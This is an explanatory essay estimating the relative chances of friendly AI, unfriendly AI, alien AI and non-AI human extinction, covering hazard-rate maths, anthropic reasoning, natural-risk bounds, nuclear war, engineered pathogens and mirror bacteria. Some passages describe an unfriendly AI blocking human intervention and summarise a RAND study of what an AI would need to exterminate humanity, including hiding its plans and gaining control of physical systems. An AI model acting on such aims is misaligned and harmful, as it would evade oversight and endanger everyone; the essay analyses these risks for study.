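# The relative likelihood of friendly AI, unfriendly AI, alien AI and extinction from other causes

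## The four outcomes and how their chances can be compared

Four outcomes could settle the long-run future of humanity. People might build a superintelligent AI, one far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, that serves human aims, or they might build one that does not. An alien AI might arrive from another star. Or humanity might die out from a cause in which AI plays no leading part, such as an asteroid, a war or a disease. Estimates of how likely each outcome is draw on fossils, astronomy, expert surveys and argument. The long survival of the human lineage limits how high the rate of extinction from natural hazards could be. Most of the other published figures rest on judgement rather than measurement.

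The comparison matters because a step that avoids one danger can lead into a larger one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) illustrates this with the view, held by some people, that every existential risk (a risk of wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently crippling its prospects) is equally unacceptable. Someone with this view may prefer a plan with a supposed 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk to a plan with a definite 20% risk, even though the first plan's total risk is 85.5%.

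### What counts as each outcome

Friendly AI means a human-built superintelligent AI whose effects are what people would want on reflection. That standard goes back to Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the wishes humanity would share if people knew more and thought faster. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that the idea leaves open how much agreement is enough. One example of a friendly AI is the "Sysop" that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, an AI that would manage all the matter in the Solar System as an operating system manages a computer. It would do what the inhabitants ask, including making them superintelligent, but would refuse to kill anyone for them or give them more than their share of resources.

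Unfriendly AI means a human-built AI that takes lasting control and pursues aims people would reject, whether or not it kills everyone. In the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the makers of a superintelligent system tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It blocks anyone who tries to intervene, because intervention would mean fewer paperclips. An AI that kept people alive in permanent captivity would also count.

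Alien AI means an AI built by an extraterrestrial species, whether or not it still serves its makers. An example would be a fleet of self-copying probes from another galaxy that reaches the Solar System and starts taking the planets apart for material. Writers on AI also use "alien" for human-built minds with strange aims, but those are not alien AI here. If one of them takes lasting control, the outcome counts as unfriendly AI.

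Non-AI extinction means the death of all humans from natural or human-made causes in which AI is not the main agent, such as a war whose weapons and after-effects leave no survivors. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A disaster that killed 99% of people would still leave about 80 million alive.

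Everything else is a mixed outcome. People may never build a superintelligent AI. Many capable AI systems may exist without any of them gaining lasting control, or one may gain control and preserve only part of what people value. In *Friendly AI*, a later and much shorter text, Yudkowsky likewise counts a "genie" that considers only short-term objectives as neither friendly nor unfriendly. Because mixed outcomes are possible, a forecast that gives unfriendly AI a 10% chance does not imply a 90% chance of friendly AI.

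Yudkowsky coined the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI". He put a draft section called "Friendly AI" online in January 2001, and *What is Friendly AI?*, a short article from May 2001, contrasted "Friendly" AI with the "hostile" or "unFriendly" machines of Hollywood films. The book-length version of June 2001 counted an AI as unFriendly if its makers had not designed it on Friendly AI principles or if its friendliness had failed, so the label then depended as much on how an AI was built as on how it behaved. Researchers have since replaced this vocabulary with "AI alignment", a switch that the Alignment Forum's *friendly artificial intelligence* entry dates to around 2015. The newer term has a different meaning. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A superintelligent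 AI that faithfully served a tyrant would therefore be aligned with the tyrant but still unfriendly.

### Borderline cases

Suppose someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen, releases it, and everyone dies. A workable rule is to classify the outcome by the agent whose decisions carried it through. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort AI catastrophes in much this way. They concede that real accidents combine errors at several levels, from missing regulation to operator mistakes, but argue that most have one main contributor. Their table puts AI in dangerous biotechnology under human terror. By the same rule, the pathogen case is non-AI extinction, because the AI was a tool in a human plan. If an AI had released the pathogen on its own initiative to take over, the case would be unfriendly AI.

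A drawback of the rule is that the non-AI figure then includes part of AI's danger, because AI tools may make a lethal pathogen easier to produce. Two forecasters who agree about every fact can publish different probabilities for "extinction from AI" because only one of them includes human misuse.

Some other cases are less clear. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would be a mixed outcome, because AI would be the main agent, which rules out non-AI extinction, but would never have held lasting control. The line between natural and human-made extinction is also blurred. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) mentions a naturally emerging disease that modern technology helps to spread. Extinction from such a disease would count as non-AI extinction whether it was considered natural or human-made, so the ambiguity affects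 the estimated rate but not the classification.

### Two questions

The probabilities of the four outcomes need not add up to 100%, because some of the outcomes can happen together or one after another. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the universe may not stay empty after humanity has gone. Another species could evolve a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain for life on Earth. Extraterrestrials could settle more of our region of space than they would have if humanity had survived. If a misaligned AI had caused the extinction, it would probably colonise space itself. Non-AI extinction can therefore be followed by alien AI. A friendly AI can also meet an alien AI between the galaxies and divide the territory with it.

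We can compare the chances of the four outcomes by separating two questions: which event ends or settles the human era, and who controls the reachable universe afterwards. The reachable universe is the region that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever travel to.

| What settles the human era | Who could control the reachable universe afterwards |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | That AI and the people it serves, alone or beside alien civilisations |
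| Unfriendly AI | That AI, alone or beside alien civilisations |
| Arrival of an alien AI | The alien AI, its makers or other aliens |
| Non-AI extinction | Aliens, a later species from Earth, or nobody |
| Mixed outcome | Humans, several powers at once, or whoever comes later |

Only one event can come first, so the answers to the first question exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 100%, provided the mixed outcome is in the list. The second question requires conditional probabilities. The chance that aliens end up in control is a sum over all the rows, where each row contributes the chance of its event coming first multiplied by the chance of alien control given that event. If non-AI extinction had a 10% chance of coming first, and aliens later took the region in half of those cases, that row would contribute 5 percentage points. The region may also end up divided, with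 a friendly AI holding most of it and aliens the rest.

Which question matters more depends on what one cares about. Someone worried about people now alive will care more about the first. Brauner and Grosse-Holz focus more on the long run because they think nearly all the beings who may ever live would live in futures where somebody has colonised space.

### Hazard rates and the race between them

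Answering the first question means comparing events that have not happened yet and might happen at any time. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened so far. If the rate μ stays constant, the chance of getting through t years without the event is

e^(−μt)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model human extinction as a constant risk because this fits the survival records of a wide variety of species reasonably well. An event with a constant rate of 1 in 50 a year has an even chance of happening within about 35 years.

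Now let several hazards run side by side, independently, with constant rates that sum to Λ. The chance that none of them has struck by time t is e^(−Λt). For event i, with rate λᵢ, to come first at around time t, everything must have stayed quiet until then and event i must strike in the next short interval, which has probability λᵢ e^(−Λt) dt. Adding this up over all future times gives

chance that event i comes first = λᵢ / Λ

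or in words, its own rate divided by the sum of the rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the version with two events, in which early humans either become capable of scientific observation, at rate θ, or die out, at rate μ. The observers win that race with probability θ/(θ + μ).

Take natural extinction against superintelligent AI. From the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, the same researchers derive a natural extinction rate probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. For the arrival of superintelligent AI, assume 1 in 50 a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Then

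(1/870,000) / (1/870,000 + 1/50) = 1/17,401

and natural extinction comes first about once in 17,400 races. The result is not very sensitive to the invented number. If superintelligent AI had a rate of only 1 in 1,000 a year, natural extinction would still come first just once in 871. Even with the most cautious of the natural bounds, 1 in 14,000 a year, and AI back at 1 in 50, the figure is once in 281.

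The race leaves out which kind of AI arrives, so a second judgement is needed to split the AI arrival rate between friendly and unfriendly AI. If 60% of the superintelligent AIs that people might build would be friendly, friendly AI would have a rate of 0.6 × 1/50, or about 1 in 83 a year. Nearly all the disagreement over the AI outcomes concerns this split and the arrival rate, and neither has a track record comparable to two million years of human survival.

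Both assumptions behind the formula are also doubtful. The hazards are not independent if one makes another more likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that a global catastrophe short of extinction could lead to a careless arms race over AI, and so raise the rate for unfriendly AI. The assumption of constant rates is more clearly wrong, since the rate for superintelligent AI was zero for almost all of human history. The probability of survival can still be calculated when rates change, by replacing μt with the accumulated hazard, the integral of μ from now until t. But the simple ratio no longer gives the probability that a particular outcome happens first.

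Changing rates are also why the ranking of outcomes by 2100 can differ from the ranking in the long run. If the rates were constant, the ranking would be the same at every horizon, because the chance that event i comes first and within T years would be (λᵢ/Λ)(1 − e^(−ΛT)), and the second factor is the same for every event.

Suppose instead that human-made extinction has a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year for the next hundred years and zero after that, because people have learned to control the dangerous technologies. Natural extinction continues at 1 in 870,000 a year indefinitely, and nothing else can happen. Between 2026 and 2100, the human-made risk is about 7% and the natural risk is less than 0.01%. Over unlimited time, the human-made risk levels off at about 9.5%, and natural extinction accounts for the other 90.5%. Both rankings are correct for their periods. The period matters even more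 for alien AI, because a distant expanding civilisation may need millions or billions of years to reach us, so a forecast for this century can put its chance near zero whatever its long-run chance. A probability without a date attached is therefore very hard to compare with another.

### What one's own existence can tell

There are no past cases to count for alien civilisations or for the total length of human history, so some arguments start from the fact that observers like us exist now. These arguments rely on one of two rules, which often give conflicting results. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that one should give more weight to possible worlds that contain more observers in one's own situation.

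A coin flip like the one in LessWrong's *self indication assumption* entry shows how SSA and SIA differ. If the coin lands heads, the world contains one person, in Room 1, and if it lands tails, it contains two, in Rooms 1 and 2. You are in one of the rooms and do not know which. Under SSA, tails has a probability of 1/2, because both worlds were certain to contain somebody. Under SIA, each of the three possible people has a 1/3 chance of being you, and two of them exist only on tails, so tails has a probability of 2/3.

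Then you learn that you are in Room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tails falls to 1/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

If the rooms stand for places in human history, tails is the world in which humanity lasts a long time and many more people are born. Finding oneself early is then evidence against a long future under SSA, while under SIA the two effects cancel and the original odds return. A further difficulty with SSA is that someone must choose the reference class. A future with many AI minds makes an early human's position look very unusual if those minds count as observers, but makes no difference if they don't.

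SIA can also go wrong when applied to aliens if one treats it as a rule that worlds with more observers are always more likely. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) describes the correct method. The first step is to weight each possible world by its total number of observers. The second is to update on what humans know about their own position, by multiplying by the fraction of those observers who share that knowledge. The total cancels, leaving the number of observers whose information matches ours. These are members of a civilisation at the human stage, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region that expanding civilisations have not filled. Their number is higher in worlds where life starts more often, but only up to a point. If expanding civilisations fill space too early, few civilisations reaching the human stage at that date will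 find their surroundings empty.

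## The chance of extinction from natural causes

Humans have survived asteroids, eruptions and disease for as long as humans have existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use that fact to calculate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. The limit covers all natural hazards at once, including any that nobody has discovered. Adding up the risks from individual hazards instead would rely on very uncertain probabilities and could miss the undiscovered ones.

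### From survival to a yearly limit

The calculation uses the earlier formula for surviving t years at a constant yearly risk μ, e^(−μt). The oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia date from about 195,000 years ago, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 200,000. A high risk would make such a long survival very unlikely. To find the risk at which it would have been a one-in-ten event, we solve

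e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1

which gives μ = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If we demand a one-in-a-million event instead, the numerator becomes 13.8 and the answer is about 1 in 14,000. Any higher risk would make the human record even more of a fluke than that.

The same calculation works for older starting points.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 event | Yearly risk that makes it a 1-in-a-million event |
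|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The often-quoted 1 in 870,000 is the least secure number in the table because it combines the longest record with the looser standard of proof. It also depends on the assumption that we have the same extinction rate as our predecessors. That is debatable, because the genus *Homo* contained several species for much of its history and could lose some of them without dying out, whereas *Homo sapiens* is now its only species.

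One in ten is the chance of seeing this record if the true risk were 1 in 87,000. This and the other figures are not the probability that the true risk is above the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a view of which risks were plausible before looking at the record. For someone who started by treating all values of μ as equally plausible, the chance that the true risk exceeds 1 in 87,000 is also 10%. But *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) points out that someone who started with a strong belief in high risks could still conclude that the risk is above the limit.

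The chance of extinction within a period of T years is 1 − e^(−μT), so each yearly limit implies a limit for any longer period:

| Yearly risk | Over a century | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 1.1% | 68% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 51% | over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits, so the true risk of humanity dying out from natural causes within a million years could be many times lower than 68%. The constant rate also cannot be extended indefinitely because, according to *Extinction of the human species*, the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years.

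### Checks against fossils and known hazards

If the limits are sound, other mammals should not be dying out much faster than the limits allow for us. Fossil-based estimates of the median extinction rate for mammals run as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 556,000 for a typical species. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4, or 1 in 2.5 million. DNA-based estimates are 0.219 to 0.359 for primates and 0.023 for mammals in general, though other researchers have criticised the methods behind them.

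Our extinct relatives are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction was constant, those medians imply an annual risk of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million, respectively. Our ancestors probably caused some of these extinctions, so they are a doubtful guide to purely natural risk.

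Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that all of these rates are consistent with their upper bound. The rates are clearly consistent with 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000, but less so with 1 in 870,000, since the highest mammal estimate is about one and a half times that rate. Humans may well be safer than a typical mammal because of their large population, wide range and varied diet, but then the case for 1 in 870,000 rests partly on those advantages as well as on the comparison with other mammals.

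The individual hazards can also be checked, because a hazard that kills everyone cannot strike more often than the limit allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect these estimates of how often the main ones occur:

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km of material | 1.1 million years (2004 estimate) or 17,000 years (2018 estimate) |
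| Flood basalt, a vast and long-lasting outpouring of lava | 32 million years |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |
| Vacuum collapse, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached | over 1 billion years |

Eruptions of this size can be more frequent than the limits on extinction risk allow for extinction itself, because they do not usually threaten the species. The 2018 estimate of their frequency, 1 in 17,000, is well above two of the three limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it also exceeds their most cautious bound, 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago, and people survived it. *Extinction of the human species* reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction.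 It also cites a much wider range for the frequency of eruptions as large as Toba, from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million.

Similarly, some researchers place asteroids of around 1 km below the threshold for a global catastrophe. If we leave out those asteroids and the smaller eruptions, and assume pessimistically that every other event in the table would kill everyone, the total risk is about 1 in 4.7 million a year, less than a fifth of the 1-in-870,000 limit. Most of that total comes from the larger asteroids, and even a 10 km impact might leave survivors. Disease, gradual environmental change and unknown hazards could account for the rest of the risk that the limit allows, but they may add far less.

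Mass extinctions are the last check, and they are rarer still. The fossil record of the past 541 million years contains five major ones, or less than one per 100 million years. Adding 13 lesser ones brings the frequency to about one per 30 million years.

### The anthropic shadow

A long record of survival might be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if catastrophes sterilised the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. They claim that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers or prevent them from arising.

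In the paper's main example, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption with survivors, and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors will have seen an eruption in about 5/55 of the periods, or one in 11. The true frequency of 50% is 5.5 times the frequency in their records.

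#### How much the shadow could change the limit

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test their limit against this objection. They suppose that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before anyone could study the past. If that step takes a long time, every species that manages it will have a long history, however high its risk of extinction was. They therefore take it as given that humanity reached the step before dying out, and ask how strongly 200,000 years of survival still counts as evidence against a high risk.

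In their simplest model the step has a constant chance of happening each year. When it is expected to happen quickly, the original limits stand. When it is extremely slow, the chance e^(−μt) in the original calculation becomes

e^(−μt) × (1 + μt)

and the limits weaken from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. However slow the step, the limits never change by as much as a factor of two. Applied to the two-million-year record, the same formula would turn 1 in 870,000 into about 1 in 514,000.

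The effect is so small because species that face a high risk of extinction and still produce scientists must have produced them early. Suppose species typically go extinct after 1,000 years but typically need a million years to produce scientists. The few that succeed will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists will find a much shorter history than our 200,000 years.

This reasoning fails if the step cannot happen early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also model a step that takes a fixed time. If that time is close to 200,000 years, humanity's survival record is no longer evidence against a high risk. They find this implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years is e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who believes that humanity was that lucky should also allow that science could arrive early,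 which would require less luck. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing varied by more than 100,000 years between human communities, it was probably not fixed.

If humanity had been extraordinarily lucky, we might expect to find traces of narrow escapes, and the Toba eruption is one possible case. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption reduced the human population to about 1,000. Later evidence is mostly against this. Sediment from Lake Malawi contains no sign of a volcanic winter, people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes had no population collapse in that period. A short, severe catastrophe with a quick recovery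 remains possible.

#### Whether there is a shadow at all

Thomas rejects the whole correction. He argues that the eruption example starts from a known risk and works out what survivors will see, whereas we know what we see and need to estimate the risk. Survivors with a 50% eruption risk would indeed see few eruptions, but there would be very few such survivors.

An example shows how the two effects offset each other. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and seen one eruption. Given that they survived, this record is about four times as probable with an eruption risk of 1/2 as with a risk of 1/11. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods was only 0.14% with the higher risk, against 39% with the lower one. When we combine these two effects, the evidence favours 1/11, the observed frequency, by about 72 to 1.

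Thomas makes the same complaint about the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. He objects that it takes for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce scientists, when that is itself evidence of a low risk. The full evidence is that humanity has survived for t years and reached the step within that time. The probability of this is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance of reaching the step within t years. The second factor does not depend on μ, so it does not affect the comparison between risks, and the original limits still apply. This is true even if the step takes a fixed time.

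To show that our need to survive in order to observe our history is irrelevant, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose own planet faces no danger. She could have discovered that humanity had died out, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she should take humanity's long survival as a sign of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why either fact should bear on the frequency of eruptions, and I find it hard to see one either.

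His argument depends on the premise that Jill should match her expectations to the known chances, without first imagining that she has no idea who she is. Philosophers who start from that imagined ignorance need a rule such as SSA or SIA. A worked example in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* suggests that SSA does not create an anthropic shadow either. It compares a world where a cold war has a 99% chance of ending in extinction with one where the chance is 10%, and treats the two as equally likely at first. Under both rules, people who find themselves alive after the cold war should favour the safer world by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival was 90% there and 1% in the other.

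The two rules agree in that example because every surviving world has the same total population. With natural extinction, a lower yearly risk also means a longer expected future with more people in it, so SSA shifts some probability back towards higher risks, as in the example of the two rooms. This is the doomsday argument, and it would apply even if no catastrophe had ever threatened our ancestors. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a rule with a similar feature. They multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of being that person among all observers in a chosen class. Long survival raises the first factor, but a large future population lowers the second. The remaining dispute is therefore more about the size of the future population than about bias in the record of the past.

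#### A limit that avoids the problem

Tegmark and Bostrom estimate an upper limit on how often the most extreme catastrophes happen, without using the Earth's survival as evidence. If such catastrophes often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few places would survive long enough for observers to evolve on planets that formed late. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Combining this with a model of when habitable planets form, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once per billion years.

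A model based on marine fossils gives a comparable result. *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020) puts the chance that life on Earth would survive its random extinction events until now at about 15%. Spread evenly over 4 billion years, that is a risk of roughly 1 in 2 billion a year. The model applies the extinction rate of the last 540 million years to the whole history of life, which may not be justified. Both figures are for the extinction of all life on a planet. A much smaller catastrophe could kill all humans, so neither figure can replace the limit from the human record.

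### Modern conditions

The survival record puts an upper limit only on risks that have stayed the same or declined. Our ancestors lived for two million years without nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, so their survival is no evidence about either. Quoting 1 in 870,000 as the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI would therefore be a mistake.

Technology also increases some natural risks and reduces others. The clearest reduction is in the risk from asteroids. Asteroids over 1 km across hit Earth once every 500,000 years, which implies a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now traced the paths of 95% of these asteroids, and *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. Humans also live in far more places than they did 200,000 years ago, so a regional disaster is less likely to reach everyone.

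However, air travel can carry a local disease around the world, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The same review reports Baum's (2023) objection that the limit ignores how natural threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Societies that depend on electricity and long-distance trade might cope worse with a volcanic winter than foragers did. This is a good reason to expect more collapses, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, which would also require the deaths of the people who can feed themselves without electricity or long-distance trade.

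The limit is still useful for judging such claims, because it shows how much modern conditions would have to have raised the risk. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, modern conditions must have multiplied the original risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the tightest limit is right. A tenfold increase in every natural risk would raise that tightest limit to 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.11% per century.

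## The chance of extinction from war, disease and other human-made causes

The formula that gave a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural hazards is of little use for human-made ones, because nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years and some of the most feared biological hazards do not exist yet. With 81 years in place of 200,000, the yearly risk that would have left humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving is 2.303/81, or about 1 in 35. At that rate, extinction within a century would be 94% likely. Humanity's survival so far therefore rules out only risks far higher than anyone proposes, and it sets no limit on the risk from hazards that do not exist yet.

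The alternative is to split the path to extinction into three steps and estimate each of them:

chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × chance that it kills nearly everyone × chance that the survivors fail to recover

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Failing to recover must mean dying out, because survivors who farmed forever without rebuilding an industrial society would count as a mixed outcome.

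Multiplication makes the answer both small and very uncertain. Three factors of 10% give 0.1%, but if each could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, the answer could be anywhere from one in a million to certainty. In *Extinction of the human species*, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge writes that with no similar extinctions to draw on, we "must fumble in the dark with what we have". His 2025 review reaches these conclusions about each cause:

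| Cause | Conclusion about extinction |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Unlikely to cause it directly, but would severely weaken the response to other threats |
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely as the main cause |
| Engineered pathogen | No robust estimate, and experts disagree widely |
| Climate change | Direct risk appears very low to some researchers, while others think the worst cases need more study |
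| Pollution, soil erosion and resource depletion | Could weaken civilisation, but a direct link to extinction is implausible |
| Particle physics experiments | No risk under the most favoured theories; older estimates for one collider ran from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Technologies not yet developed | Plausibly the greatest direct risk |

### How hard it is to kill everyone

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, so much of what they found also applies to human attackers.

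The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so an attacker would have to leave fewer than one person in a million alive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. It would need the last because it would still have to kill the survivors after society had collapsed.

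Human attackers have a particular difficulty with that final stage because they would have to die too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to weaponise anthrax, wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. By Vermeer's figure, those members might have been enough to revive the species even if the cult had fully succeeded.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good reason not to treat the study as reassurance about AI. It matters less for extinction from other causes, because no human group is likely to have that much control or time.

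### Nuclear war

Nuclear war requires no new technology. The world's arsenals have shrunk from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, but *Extinction of the human species* cites rising tension between nuclear powers and the failure to renew arms treaties as reasons to think the risk of war remains high.

Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities, industrial sites and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim sunlight for years, and crops would fail. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expected less soot and a milder outcome. But even under the higher estimate, about 3 billion people would survive.

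The second step in the chain is therefore the weakest. Vermeer's team thought that some people would probably survive even if every warhead in the world were launched. Strikes on the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. These findings depend on the size of today's arsenals, so they could be weaker after a new arms race.

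### Engineered pathogens

Natural epidemics have come closer to wiping out whole populations than any war. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's people, and by one estimate, diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. A disease that killed 90% of people worldwide today would leave about 800 million survivors. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural disease could do this alone.

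Someone designing a pathogen could try to overcome both obstacles. *Extinction of the human species* describes two scenarios from Gopal and colleagues (2023). In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases disrupt food, water, power and policing until civilisation collapses. In the "stealth" scenario, an infection with a long incubation period and no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity. The stealth scenario is the more worrying extinction risk because people would not know to isolate themselves.

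Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly 100% of those infected. A combination would leave far fewer survivors than a single pathogen. If two pathogens each killed 99.99% of people, and surviving one gave no advantage against the other, only about 80 of 8 billion people would survive both. This calculation assumes that both pathogens reach everyone. A remote community that cut off contact in time would escape both.

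Reaching such communities is the hardest part, and the RAND researchers could not determine whether an attacker would succeed. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could neither show that the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

Published estimates differ just as much. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) called the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the coming century. His figure includes existential catastrophes short of extinction, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, has criticised Ord's estimate as too high.

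### Mirror-image bacteria

Isolation might fail against mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth almost exclusively uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and mirror bacteria would use the reverse. They could not evolve from existing life because too many molecules would have to change at once, but a laboratory might be able to make them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create it.

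Much of biological defence depends on the shapes of molecules, so immune systems might not detect mirror bacteria, the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not attack them, and most antibiotics would probably fail. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. They might spread through the environment and infect plants and animals as well as people, so a community that avoided all contact with outsiders could still lose its crops. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that protecting all the affected species would probably be impossible.

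These predictions about mirror bacteria are extrapolations. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Computer simulations support the claim that few antibiotics would work against them. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the evidence on immune systems is weaker, partly because some of the sugars that immune systems use to recognise invaders vary in handedness between species. Researchers could test immune recognition without making a mirror organism, but they would have to make mirror bacteria to get a firm answer on whether they would overrun natural ones.

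WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The geneticist George Church thinks it is closer. He says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. This shows that biologists are getting better at assembling cells from non-living parts, though SpudCell is not a mirror cell and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* does not count it as alive.

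UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). But no binding global ban exists, and many of the funding rules do not cover private money.

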